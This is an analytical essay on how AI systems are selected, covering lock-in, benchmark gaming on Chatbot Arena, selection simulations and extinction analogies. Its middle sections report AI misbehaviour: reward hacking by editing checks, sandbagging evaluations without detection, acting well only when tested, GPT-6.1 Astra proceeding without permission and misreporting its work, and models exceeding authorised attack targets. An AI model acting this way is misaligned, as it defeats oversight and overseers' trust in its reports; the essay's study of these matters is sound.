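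This is a warning, not a measurement, and the example is less clear-cut than it looks because many text-diffusion models are themselves transformers and can use the same chips. The mismatch is mainly in the serving software, which runs finished models for customers. Much of this software saves time by storing intermediate results for earlier tokens, which works when those tokens stay fixed, but a diffusion model may keep revising them. Existing infrastructure can therefore favour one way of generating text over another even within the same architecture. It also favours hybrid models, which combine attention with other kinds of layer and can still use part of that infrastructure.

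Lock-in can also form around the connections between a model and other software. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of railway gauges. A gauge is more valuable to a railway when more of the railways it connects with use the same one. A similar case in AI is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that lets a model use outside tools such as calendars and databases. Anthropic published it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google announced support for it in the spring of 2025.

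A common format reduces the number of connectors that developers have to build. Connecting each of 5 models to each of 20 tools takes 100 separate connectors without a common format, but only 25 with one, because each model and each tool needs just one connector. A rival format would have to offer enough benefit for both model companies and toolmakers to do this work again. MCP could therefore last a long time even if a somewhat better protocol appeared.

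But MCP's persistence would not protect Anthropic's models. If a company's tools all use a common format, the company can replace its model without rebuilding the connections. The format in which programs send requests to OpenAI's models does not protect those models either, because many competing suppliers accept it. A standard can thus be locked in while the models that use it become easier to replace.

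Prompts, the written instructions a company gives a model, are harder to move. A company may have spent months adjusting their wording to suit one model, and another model may respond differently to the same words. Before switching, the company has to retest its prompts and fix any that no longer work. This favours the current model over all others, including the same developer's next one. If the developer withdraws the old model, its customers have to do much of this work anyway, so competitors have a better chance of winning them over.

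This lock-in differs from the kind in Arthur's model, where customers benefit when others adopt the same technology, so a leading technology also attracts new customers. A company's own prompts discourage it from switching models but give new customers no reason to join, so they can help a model keep its users without helping it spread.

### The reply of Liebowitz and Margolis

Many economists doubt that inferior technologies stay locked in for long when better ones are available. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis point out that nearly everything depends on the past in some way. A person may part their hair on the left for life because of a whim, with no harm done. People may also regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew at the time. In their view, a market has failed only if the mistake is "remediable", meaning that somebody could have known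 of a better option and there was a feasible way to reach it at a cost below the gain.

Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a numerical example of Arthur's. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B, but B improves faster and is the better choice once there are more than thirty adopters. If everyone takes the higher immediate payoff, everyone takes A. Liebowitz and Margolis ask what these adopters know. If they know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can all choose B. If nobody knows that B will improve, nobody could have avoided the mistake. If B's owner knows, it can pay early adopters to choose B, giving the very first one more than 6, and recover the money from later adopters.

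A's owner can offer incentives too, but B will eventually create more value, so B's owner can afford to spend more. This works only if B's owner can raise the money and later collect enough of the gain. Companies that sell trained models can do both, at least in principle. The argument is weaker for an architecture that anyone may copy, because a company that paid others to adopt it would share the later gains with its competitors. A chip maker that designed hardware for the new architecture might still find it worthwhile to pay for adoption.

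Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the competition between two formats for home video recorders. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, the electronics company RCA introduced machines that used the rival VHS format and could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. VHS was outselling Betamax in the United States within months, and by more than two to one by mid-1979. By 1983, Betamax's share of the world market had fallen to 12%.

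Arthur had used the competition between VHS and Betamax as an example of lock-in and suggested that the market might have chosen the worse format. Liebowitz and Margolis found little evidence that it had. In four reviews of picture quality, *Consumer Reports* preferred VHS twice and Betamax once, and found no difference in the fourth. Customers wanted longer recordings, and VHS provided them.

VHS's win over Betamax is good evidence that an early lead can be fragile. But VHS arrived when most households had not yet bought a recorder, so it could win by attracting new customers without persuading many Betamax owners to switch. AI is in a similar position while its use grows quickly. If use doubles in a year, this year's use makes up only half of next year's. Early leads should become harder to overturn when growth slows. The end of the video competition also looks much like Arthur's model,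 since every manufacturer except Sony had adopted VHS by 1984.

The "remediable" standard has its own weakness, since whenever customers stay with a worse technology, one can say that coordinating a switch would have cost more than it was worth. Liebowitz and Margolis accept this reasoning and treat the cost of coordination like any other cost. That may be right for policy, but a technology that survives because coordination is expensive still owes its survival to its early adoption.

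### Telling lock-in from superiority

Researchers could test whether an established architecture survives through lock-in or because it is better by training it and a challenger on the same data with the same amount of computation, and giving engineers equal time to write efficient software for each. If the challenger performs as well per operation but runs less efficiently on existing chips, the incumbent's advantage is that it suits those chips. If the challenger still performs worse, the incumbent is probably better. This test would not show how well the challenger would run on a chip designed for it, but engineers can estimate that before anyone builds one.

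If chance decided which technology won, separate markets should sometimes settle on different winners, as countries did with which side of the road to drive on. VHS won in the United States, Europe and Japan, which is evidence against chance. The main Chinese and American language models are nearly all transformers, but this is weaker evidence because their developers read the same research and mostly use similar chips.

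For trained models, the most useful comparison is between new and existing customers. If new customers choose a competitor while similar existing customers stay with the older model, switching costs are probably holding the existing ones. If both groups choose the older model, it may be better, or customers may value the software and expertise that its popularity has attracted. Researchers could test this by checking whether customers still choose the older model once a common format makes that software work with every model.

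The size of the gain from switching matters too. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year on a model and could get equally good results from another for 30% less. If moving costs $20,000, the company recovers the money in eight months, so the cost of moving wouldn't by itself explain a decision to stay. If moving costs $200,000, recovery takes almost seven years, longer than either model is likely to remain on sale, and staying is the sensible choice. But the company needs a reliable test to know that the results would be equally good.

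## The view that tests decide

A company can't know in advance how well a new model will do its work, so it looks at test results before switching. Developers also use test results to choose which of several candidate versions of a model to sell. On the view that tests decide, a form's growth factor depends on its scores, because people fund, release, buy and build on whatever scores well.

This view makes different predictions from the economic one only where a system's scores don't match its usefulness. If a model scores well because it is good and sells for the same reason, the test has informed buyers without changing the outcome. Evidence for this view would have to come from cases in which the higher-scoring of two equally useful systems gains more users, or in which a low score keeps a system from reaching customers at all.

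### From a score to descendants

Tests start to matter inside the laboratory, when a developer chooses which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer typically ends up with several variants of a new model that are similar overall but better at different tasks. A clear lead on a public leaderboard can tip the choice towards one of them. That variant gets customers, and the developer is likely to build on it. The others may never be used or built on, even if their scores were only slightly lower.

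After release, companies use test scores as advertising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, opens with results on mathematics, puzzles and hacking. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the page for its successor, lists cost next to the scores. OpenAI claims a result 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra's on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. This measure resembles the full cost per success from the economic view, but it uses the benchmark's tasks instead of the buyer's own and leaves out the costs of checking and damage.

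There is less evidence for the remaining steps. Singh and colleagues write that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding. Eicher (2026) states in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* that high-scoring models are used more and therefore leave more descendants. Both claims are plausible, but neither paper measures how much a given rise in score increases funding or use.

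### Selecting on an imperfect measure

Every score contains some random error, so choosing the highest score also selects for lucky errors. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the best result. If the errors are normally distributed, the published score will exceed the variant's true score by about two standard errors on average, where the standard error is the typical size of the random error in one score.

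| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

Most of the excess comes from the first few variants. Going from 1 variant to 10 adds about one and a half standard errors, and going from 27 to 50 adds only a quarter of one.

Real variants also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If σ_t is the spread of true quality and σ_e the standard error, the genuine part is, on average,

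σ_t² / (σ_t² + σ_e²)

Animal breeders use the same rule to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. If the true spread is 20 points and the standard error is 10, the best of 27 variants will score about 45 points above the average variant, of which 36 are real and 9 are luck. If the variants don't differ at all, the best will still score 20 points above the average, all of it luck.

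Even a real lead on a test is a lead only in what the test measures. If that quantity has a correlation of ρ with usefulness to customers, choosing the best of 27 systems on an error-free test improves usefulness by about 2ρ standard deviations, which is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.6 at a correlation of 0.3. A mediocre test is therefore better than choosing at random, provided that the correlation stays the same while people select on it. But the correlation often weakens once the test becomes a target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. AI developers can train a model on material that resembles the test, and its score then rises much faster than its usefulness.

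### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena, which runs the site, converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. On the site's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the contests between them.

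Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. From contests they collected between January and March 2025, they found that some companies had been testing many unnamed variants at once and did not have to publish the scores. Meta had 27 variants on the site before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none.

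The researchers then tried the method themselves, entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and whose models they entered. They disclose this and say their own experience on the leaderboard prompted the study.

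LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the gap was ordinary noise. It also says that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that large laboratories submit more because they develop more. LMArena calculates that choosing the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

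A rough calculation supports what the operators say about the size of the effect. Between two evenly matched models, a one-point lead raises the chance of winning by about 0.14 percentage points, so the standard error of a score after n votes is roughly 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes per variant, this is about 6 points, and the best of 50 equal variants would score about 14 points too high. The intervals in the Cohere experiment were wider, at about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error near 11 points. With that error, the best of 27 equal variants would score about 22 points too high. The researchers' experiment shows that a gap smaller than this can span four places in the ranking.

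The paper's larger figures have weaker support. Its summary of the simulations gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20 variants. LMArena objects that both figures depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. By the table above, the 100-point figure requires a spread of about 65 points and the 50-point figure about 27. The one real pair of different variants was 38 points apart, which would be typical of a spread of about 34. A single pair is weak evidence, but it makes the 50-point figure more believable than the 100-point one.

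The operators are right that new votes dilute the error, though perhaps not as quickly as they imply. If a model enters with 3,000 votes that overrate it by chance, and those votes continue to count, half of the excess remains after another 3,000. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Under the same assumption, 60% of the excess would remain at that point. Much of the publicity for a new model comes in its first days, when new votes have had the least time to correct the score.

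The programmer Simon Willison wrote that the operators' first reply on social media didn't address the main point, which is that a company can enter dozens of variants without publishing the losing scores. LMArena's policy, updated that September, still restricts the leaderboard to generally available models, so the scores of discarded variants don't appear on it (LMArena, 2025).

Training on the site's data may matter more than lucky votes. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the contest data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. The researchers fine-tuned a model with different proportions of this data. Raising the proportion from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that the result does not carry over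 to human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions which another AI model grades. This fairly limits the claim, but large gains on one benchmark and small ones elsewhere are what Goodhart's law predicts.

Researchers could also use the noise in the site's scores to test whether scores cause adoption. Two models of equal quality can end up several places apart by luck. If researchers compared many models that had narrowly gained or missed a high rank, any later difference in users or downloads would be due to the ranking. Without such a comparison, they can't rule out that popular models rank highly because people like them, and would be just as popular without the leaderboard.

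We also can't learn much about architectures from the choice among variants. Variants of one model usually share a design and most of their training, so a test can determine which variant reaches the public, but the same architecture survives whichever one is chosen.

### When a benchmark wears out

A test can select only among models that score differently on it, so it stops selecting once every leading model passes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (a set of very hard mathematics problems), 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench (which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks). None of these tests can show that a later model is much better. Eleven weeks later, the launch page for GPT-6.2 Astra led with Agents' Last Exam and a test of scientific work instead.

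A model tailored to one benchmark keeps its advantage only while people use that benchmark, so replacing benchmarks weakens the view that tests decide. Suppose models vary equally in general ability and in tricks that work on only one test. General ability then accounts for half of the winner's lead on a single test, and for five sixths of it if buyers average five tests that each reward different tricks. A lineage that keeps scoring well as the tests change has probably improved at something customers can use, and on the economic view it should also do well.

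This reasoning fails if the new tests share the old ones' bias. OpenAI wrote two of the benchmarks that its November page cites: GDPval v2, an internal test of long professional projects, and LifeVal, a test of everyday tasks. A company that writes its own tests can choose tasks that suit its models, even unintentionally. Replacing tests often also makes it harder to compare models over time. OpenAI replaced some of GPT-6 Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of release and published new results for the same model, according to the change log in its system card, the technical safety report that accompanies a model (OpenAI, 2026). On the same day it corrected the model's scores on a health benchmark, which it had run with the wrong settings.

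### Simulated populations under testing

If tests decide what developers copy, the population could fill up with models that are good at passing them. Eicher studied this in a simulation where each model holds a set of "beliefs", meaning anything that influences its behaviour. Every belief has an alignment signal, which is its effect on the test score, and a true value, which is its effect on the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it raises the score but has negative true value, whether or not there is any intention to deceive.

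Test questions activate some of a model's beliefs, and the model's score F is the average signal of those beliefs, weighted by how strongly each is activated. The simulation draws parents for the next generation with probabilities proportional to e^(βF), where β is the strength of selection. A model that scores 0.1 higher than another is about 1.1 times as likely to become a parent at β = 1 and 4.5 times as likely at β = 15.

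The correlation ρ between signal and value represents the quality of the test. In the simplest version, the expected proportion of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

This gives 25% for a worthless test, about 17% at a correlation of 0.5, about 10% at 0.8, and zero for a perfect test. Eicher ran the simulation in five increasingly complex stages, with 50 or slightly more runs per setting.

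In the first stage, with no mutation, the worthless test raised the proportion of deceptive beliefs from 25% to 35%, and the average true value ended near zero. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained and the average true value rose to 0.40. The final test scores were nearly the same with both tests, between 0.39 and 0.43, so nobody could have told from the scores alone which test was worthless and which was perfect.

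In the second stage, varying selection strength and test quality together changed little. Stronger selection may have slightly lowered true value when the correlation was below 0.6.

The third stage drew beliefs from three clusters, which Eicher labelled benign, neutral and deceptive. When 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, 32% of the beliefs in the final population were deceptive. The 32% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, including some from the neutral cluster, which is centred close to zero on both scales. Part of the apparent increase, which Eicher finds troubling, was therefore present before selection began.

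Mutation had a much clearer effect in the fourth stage, where it raised the average score under strong selection from 0.70 to 0.96. True value did not rise with the score, and was slightly lower under strong selection (−0.083) than under weak selection (−0.058). Mutation produced new variants, and selection spread the ones that scored better on the test.

In the last stage, Eicher tried to improve the testing. The table gives the changes from a baseline with a fixed test and no mutation.

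| Change to the simulation | Test score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Update questions to target common deceptive beliefs | +0.010 (not significant) | −0.060 |
| Improve the correlation between signal and value over time | −0.101 | +0.048 (borderline) |
| Both of these, plus mutation | −0.006 (not significant) | +0.122 |

The combination also lowered the deceptive proportion by about 9 percentage points, compared with 4 for the improving correlation alone. Eicher calls this synergy but did not test the measures in pairs, so two of them might work as well as all three. Eicher also concludes that the combination significantly improved the score, although the paper's results show no significant change.

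The simulation can't establish that tests decide, because Eicher built that assumption into it. True value never affects reproduction, so no customer abandons a harmful model and no company loses money on one. The improvement from better evaluation is also partly built in, since the simulation raises the correlation directly without representing how an evaluator would achieve this. The simulation is still useful as a warning that, in any population people select mainly by test, average scores can rise while the models become no better.

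### Rewarded behaviour and its motives

Eicher's populations contain deceptive beliefs from the start. Redwood Research's behavioural selection model describes how something similar could develop while a developer trains a single network, in which case selection acts on patterns inside the network instead of on finished models. Training strengthens the patterns that led to rewarded behaviour, regardless of motive, because the reward depends only on the behaviour. "Motive" here means only what steers the behaviour, and doesn't imply feelings.

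A model that is rewarded when its program passes an automatic check might want to write correct programs, to make the check report success, or to behave well until release so that it can pursue some other goal afterwards. It earns the same reward with any of these motives as long as a correct program is the only way to pass.

Different motives can earn different rewards when a task has a shortcut, such as editing the check. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 70% of the time. A motive that leads the model to take the shortcut earns more than an honest one if the developer catches fewer than 30% of shortcuts, and less if the developer catches more. On a harder task, where an honest attempt succeeds only 20% of the time, the developer has to catch more than 80% of shortcuts for the honest motive to earn more. Developers therefore need better checks to produce the same motives as they train models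 on harder tasks.

The third motive is harder to remove because it produces good behaviour whenever the model treats a situation as a test. Acting on it would require the model to recognise tests. The system card quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports more signs of this ability, called evaluation awareness, than in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when the company pushed it to evade its monitors. This shows an ability under instruction, and OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall. Still, these results make a good score weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

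Two tests of similar behaviour can lead a developer to opposite conclusions about which of two models to choose. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations.

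### Safety tests as gates on release

A safety test can have a more direct effect than a leaderboard, because a developer may refuse to sell a model that fails, even if it scores well on everything else. OpenAI made two such decisions in September 2026, with different results.

On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop attacks on them without a person guiding each step. Because of the rating, OpenAI added safeguards and restricted access, but it still released the model.

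The public version of GPT-6 Astra will review code for security problems but refuses more advanced requests, such as writing a working attack demonstration, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better*. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws* reports that approved participants in Daybreak, OpenAI's cyber-defence programme, could use the model for authorised research on vulnerabilities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* says that users on the free tier and the cheapest paid plan got no access. The same trained model therefore reached customers in several forms, each with different limits. OpenAI also monitors all external use of the model with tools, which it says takes significant computing power, so the safeguards add to the cost of serving it.

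OpenAI announced on 28 September that it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor.

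The model had improved in another respect and was less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between safety and other goals and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Many capability benchmarks reward a model for finishing long tasks, but a model that persists past an obstacle may also go beyond what it is permitted to do. Selecting models by their capability scores can therefore produce behaviour that safety tests reject.

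This is good evidence that a test can stop a release, but OpenAI chose the tests, set the bar and judged the result. It also decided during a pause in training, after a series of security incidents had drawn attention from regulators and the press, and it might have accepted the same scores a year earlier.

### What a failed test removes

Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI restarted frontier training on 1 October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers who had expected a new version in October waited two and a half to seven weeks longer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the new model as OpenAI's most capable for complex professional work. It is unclear whether OpenAI built it from GPT-6.1 Astra's weights. If it did, the lineage survived even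 though GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale. Otherwise, the tests may have ended one branch of the lineage.

GPT-6.1 Sol, the smaller model with the same version number, did go on sale, and OpenAI kept the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol. The gate applied to one trained model and did not require OpenAI to stop operating or selling its other products.

The replacement also didn't improve on GPT-6 Astra in every respect. According to the system card thezvi quotes, both GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of inaccurate reporting. The replacement may still report much more accurately than that model, but OpenAI evidently doesn't require each model to match its predecessor on every safety measure.

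How well a release test keeps out faulty models depends partly on whether developers discard or repair the models that fail. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models have a dangerous fault, and a test detects the fault 80% of the time and never fails a sound model. If developers discard the 16 models they catch, 4 of the 84 released models are faulty, or about 5%. Suppose instead that they adjust those 16 until they pass, and that half of the adjustments remove the fault while the other half only hide it from the test. All 100 models are then released, and 12 of them are faulty. Developers have a strong reason to prefer repair because it saves most of their investment in a model, but the safety of repair depends on checking the repaired model with a test that nobody used to guide the repair.

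A short delay also does relatively little harm to a large company. Suppose two companies have equal market shares and a new model would raise one company's growth factor to 1.1 times its rival's. Under the replicator rule, if that company releases the model seven weeks late, it has 50% of the market at the end of the delay instead of about 54%. A company that already has a good model on sale can survive that loss, but a start-up whose only product fails the test may run out of money during the delay.

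One failed model matters even less to the survival of a deployment form, such as always-on agents. On 29 September, the day after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI added an appendix to GPT-6 Astra's system card for "dots", a line of always-on agents. These agents do the kind of long, independent work in which GPT-6.1 Astra had overstepped its permission, and OpenAI ran them on the older model. Testing would eliminate always-on agents only if every model that could power them failed and every developer able to build them accepted the results.

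## The view that rare shocks decide

A ban, a serious accident or a collapse in funding can remove many AI systems at once, whereas a release test stops one model at a time. On the view that such shocks decide which kinds of system survive, growth in ordinary years matters less than how much of its use a kind of system keeps in the worst year. The argument comes from palaeontology.

Species die out all the time, a steady loss that palaeontologists call background extinction. In a mass extinction, the rate rises steeply across many unrelated groups. According to *Approaches to Macroevolution*, mass extinctions account for only a small fraction of lost species and genera (groups of closely related species), yet their effects can be permanent. Mammals lived alongside dinosaurs for more than 100 million years without displacing them. Mammals became dominant only after the mass extinction at the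 end of the Cretaceous period, 66 million years ago, killed every dinosaur except the birds.

### Raup's three modes of extinction

In *Extinction: Bad Genes or Bad Luck?* (1991), the palaeontologist David Raup distinguished three patterns that extinction can follow.

*The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity) following rapid extinction* formally defines a "field of bullets" as an extinction in which every species has the same probability of surviving, independently of the others. Large groups are still more likely to survive than small ones. If each AI model independently has a 10% chance of surviving, a lineage of twenty models has an 88% chance that at least one remains.

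In a "fair game", the forms worse adapted to ordinary conditions die out. A funding collapse that bankrupted the sellers with the highest costs would fit this pattern. On the economic view, the same sellers would also have failed, but later.

"Wanton extinction" is also selective, but it selects on traits that have little to do with ordinary success. For example, if a country banned every model that runs on foreign servers, even the best and cheapest model would disappear from that market if it were hosted abroad, while a mediocre domestic one would stay.

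The shock view adds something to the other views only if real shocks are random or wanton. Purely random extinction is rare in the fossil record. *Identifying the most surprising victims of mass extinction events* reports that the patterns are often strongly selective. The value of the shock view therefore depends mainly on whether the traits that help in a crisis differ from those that helped before it.

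### Molluscs at the end of the Cretaceous

In *Mass extinctions and macroevolution*, Jablonski (2005) reviews a test of this that he published in 1986. He studied fossil bivalves (clams and their relatives) and snails from the Gulf and Atlantic coasts of North America, and compared how long genera lasted in ordinary times with which ones survived the end-Cretaceous crisis. He counted a genus as rich in species if it had at least three in the study area. He counted it as widespread if at least half of its species had geographic ranges of more than 500 kilometres, and as local otherwise.

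In ordinary times, genera with many, mostly widespread species lasted significantly longer than genera with a few local ones, and the other combinations mostly fell in between. In the crisis, the number of species in a genus, the ranges of those species and the way their larvae developed made no detectable difference, but a wide range for the genus as a whole did help. A genus can cover a huge area even if each of its species is confined to one stretch of coast, so the range of a genus is a different trait from the ranges of its species. Among 213 living genera on the Pacific coast of the Americas, Jablonski and his colleagues found no significant correlation between the range of a genus and the typical range of its species.

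Lockwood (2003), in *Abundance not linked to survival across the end-Cretaceous mass extinction*, found no evidence that abundant bivalves from the same region survived better than rare ones. If AI shocks worked this way, a large market share would offer no protection in itself. The number of countries and companies in which a lineage runs would be a better counterpart to the range of a genus. A lineage of small models, each serving one national market, could outlast a more popular model that a single regulator can shut down.

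Jablonski lists studies that found widespread genera survived better than local ones in each of the five largest mass extinctions, in groups from trilobites to snails. Sea urchins at the end of the Cretaceous were the exception. Widespread genera still suffered heavy losses.

Later work makes the contrast with ordinary times less sharp. *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions* found that a wide geographic range also protects genera in ordinary times, and more strongly than in a crisis. It also found that mass extinctions were generally less selective, and that the traits that mattered varied more from group to group. This fits a mixture of weakened ordinary selection and luck better than a separate set of rules for crises. Alroy (2008) found that extinction rates vary along a smooth curve, with no sharp break between background and mass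 extinctions, though Jablonski had argued that this apparent continuity comes from including very early periods, when background rates were unusually high. The shock view can hold without a sharp break, as long as rare large events remove forms that would otherwise have survived.

Surviving a crisis also doesn't guarantee success afterwards. Jablonski examined 182 orders of marine invertebrates (an order is a much larger group than a genus) and found that an order's later persistence was unrelated to how many of its genera had survived. Recovery can also differ by region. After the Cretaceous, some groups of molluscs multiplied and then declined in North America, but changed less dramatically in Europe, North Africa and South Asia. The capacity to produce variety may matter in a recovery. In the simulations of *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, repeated random extinctions favoured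 lineages that readily generated new forms, presumably because these lineages could fill the vacated space. A laboratory that can quickly derive many different models from one survivor might have a similar advantage.

### Gould's argument about the Cambrian

Stephen Jay Gould made a bold case for luck in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale. This Canadian rock formation preserves soft-bodied animals from the Cambrian period, about 508 million years ago. Gould argued that these animals had more basic body plans than all animals do today, and that most of the plans then vanished. He saw nothing in the survivors' anatomy that would have let an observer predict their survival. He thought that if the history of life were rerun from that point, a different set would survive, perhaps without any vertebrates.

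Simon Conway Morris, who had described many of the fossils, replied in *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) that most of the strange animals were early relatives of living groups, so fewer body plans had died out than Gould believed. *Hallucigenia*, which Conway Morris had first reconstructed upside down, turned out to be related to today's velvet worms. He also pointed to convergence, the repeated evolution of similar solutions in unrelated lineages. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, evolved camera-like eyes independently. A second run might therefore produce different species that live in much the same ways.

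In 1992 Derek Briggs, Richard Fortey and Matthew Wills compared the anatomy of Cambrian arthropods, the group that includes insects and crabs, with that of living ones. They found that the Cambrian animals were about as varied as modern arthropods, not more varied as Gould had claimed. Arthropods had still become very varied very early. The finding also leaves the question of luck open, because chance can thin out a small number of designs as well as a large number. To show that chance decided which designs survived, palaeontologists would need to compare the traits of victims and survivors, as Jablonski did for molluscs.

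Gould and Conway Morris could each be right at a different level. Chance may determine which lineage survives, even if some lineage was always going to fill a given role. In AI, a shock could determine whose models people talk to without affecting whether chatbots exist.

### The arithmetic of rare shocks

Suppose that form A doubles its use in a normal year but keeps only 5% of it in a shock year. Form B grows by half in a normal year and keeps 60% in a shock year. Both start with one unit of use. After ten years, the result depends almost entirely on the number of shocks:

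| Shock years in ten | A's use | B's use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1 | 25.6 | 23.1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 9.2 |

The order of the years makes no difference, because each year's factor multiplies the total so far. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. Over a long period, the average of the yearly logarithms settles near its expected value, which gives the long-run growth rate. If s is the yearly chance of a shock, that rate is

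g = (1 − s) × ln(normal-year factor) + s × ln(shock-year factor)

B grows faster than A in the long run once s exceeds

ln(2/1.5) / [ln(2/1.5) + ln(0.6/0.05)] = ln(4/3) / ln(16) ≈ 10.4%

The numerator is A's advantage in a normal year, and the second term in the denominator is B's advantage in a shock year. B overtakes A at such a low shock probability because it keeps twelve times as much as A in a single shock year, which makes up for many years of slower growth.

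With a 20% yearly chance of a shock, the logarithms give A a typical yearly factor of about 0.96, so it shrinks, and give B about 1.25. The ordinary average wrongly puts A far ahead, at 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 1.61 against 1.32 for B, because a few lucky histories raise A's average. After ten years A's average use is about 117 units, and about 110 of those come from the 11% of cases in which no shock occurs. By the ordinary average, A would stay ahead until the yearly chance of a shock reached 48%.

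The ordinary average would be correct if shocks hit each copy independently. Suppose that 20% of A's copies run into trouble each year, each for its own reason, while the rest double. With thousands of copies, A's total use grows by a factor close to 1.61 every year. *Stochastic extinction* draws the same distinction for animals, between bad years that affect a whole population and accidents that happen to individuals. Copies of a trained model share their flaws, and often an owner and a regulator, so one event can hit all of them. Spreading a lineage across owners and countries brings it closer to the case where A wins.

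The logarithm describes the long run, and many trained models don't last that long. With a 20% yearly chance of a shock, there is a 51% chance that none occurs in three years, in which case A ends up with 8 units and B with 3.4. A developer that expects to replace its model within three years may therefore do well with A, but a company that hopes to exist for decades has more reason to prefer B.

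It is also hard to know which side of the threshold a real market is on. Even if the yearly chance of a shock were 20%, about a third of five-year periods would pass without one. The record of bans, accidents and pauses since 2023 is too short to distinguish a 5% yearly chance from a 15% one.

### The collapse of the Lisp-machine market

The AI industry went through a crisis in the late 1980s. Companies had been selling expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from human specialists) and Lisp machines (computers designed for the programming language Lisp). Lisp programs needed more memory than ordinary computers of the 1970s could easily provide, so researchers at MIT built a machine for them. Two companies, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc., then sold versions of it.

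*If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) reports that the market for Lisp machines was worth $200 million in 1986 and that Symbolics had 58% of it. Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Xerox closed its Lisp-machine spin-off in 1989, Texas Instruments discontinued its machines in 1991, and Symbolics went bankrupt in 1993. *Symbolics, Inc*, by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, reports that the company's product sales fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988.

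Expert systems also did badly, though not as badly. Forecasters had put the market at $4 billion, but Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, notes that it turned out to be about a tenth of that size. Most of the early systems Gill traced fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive.

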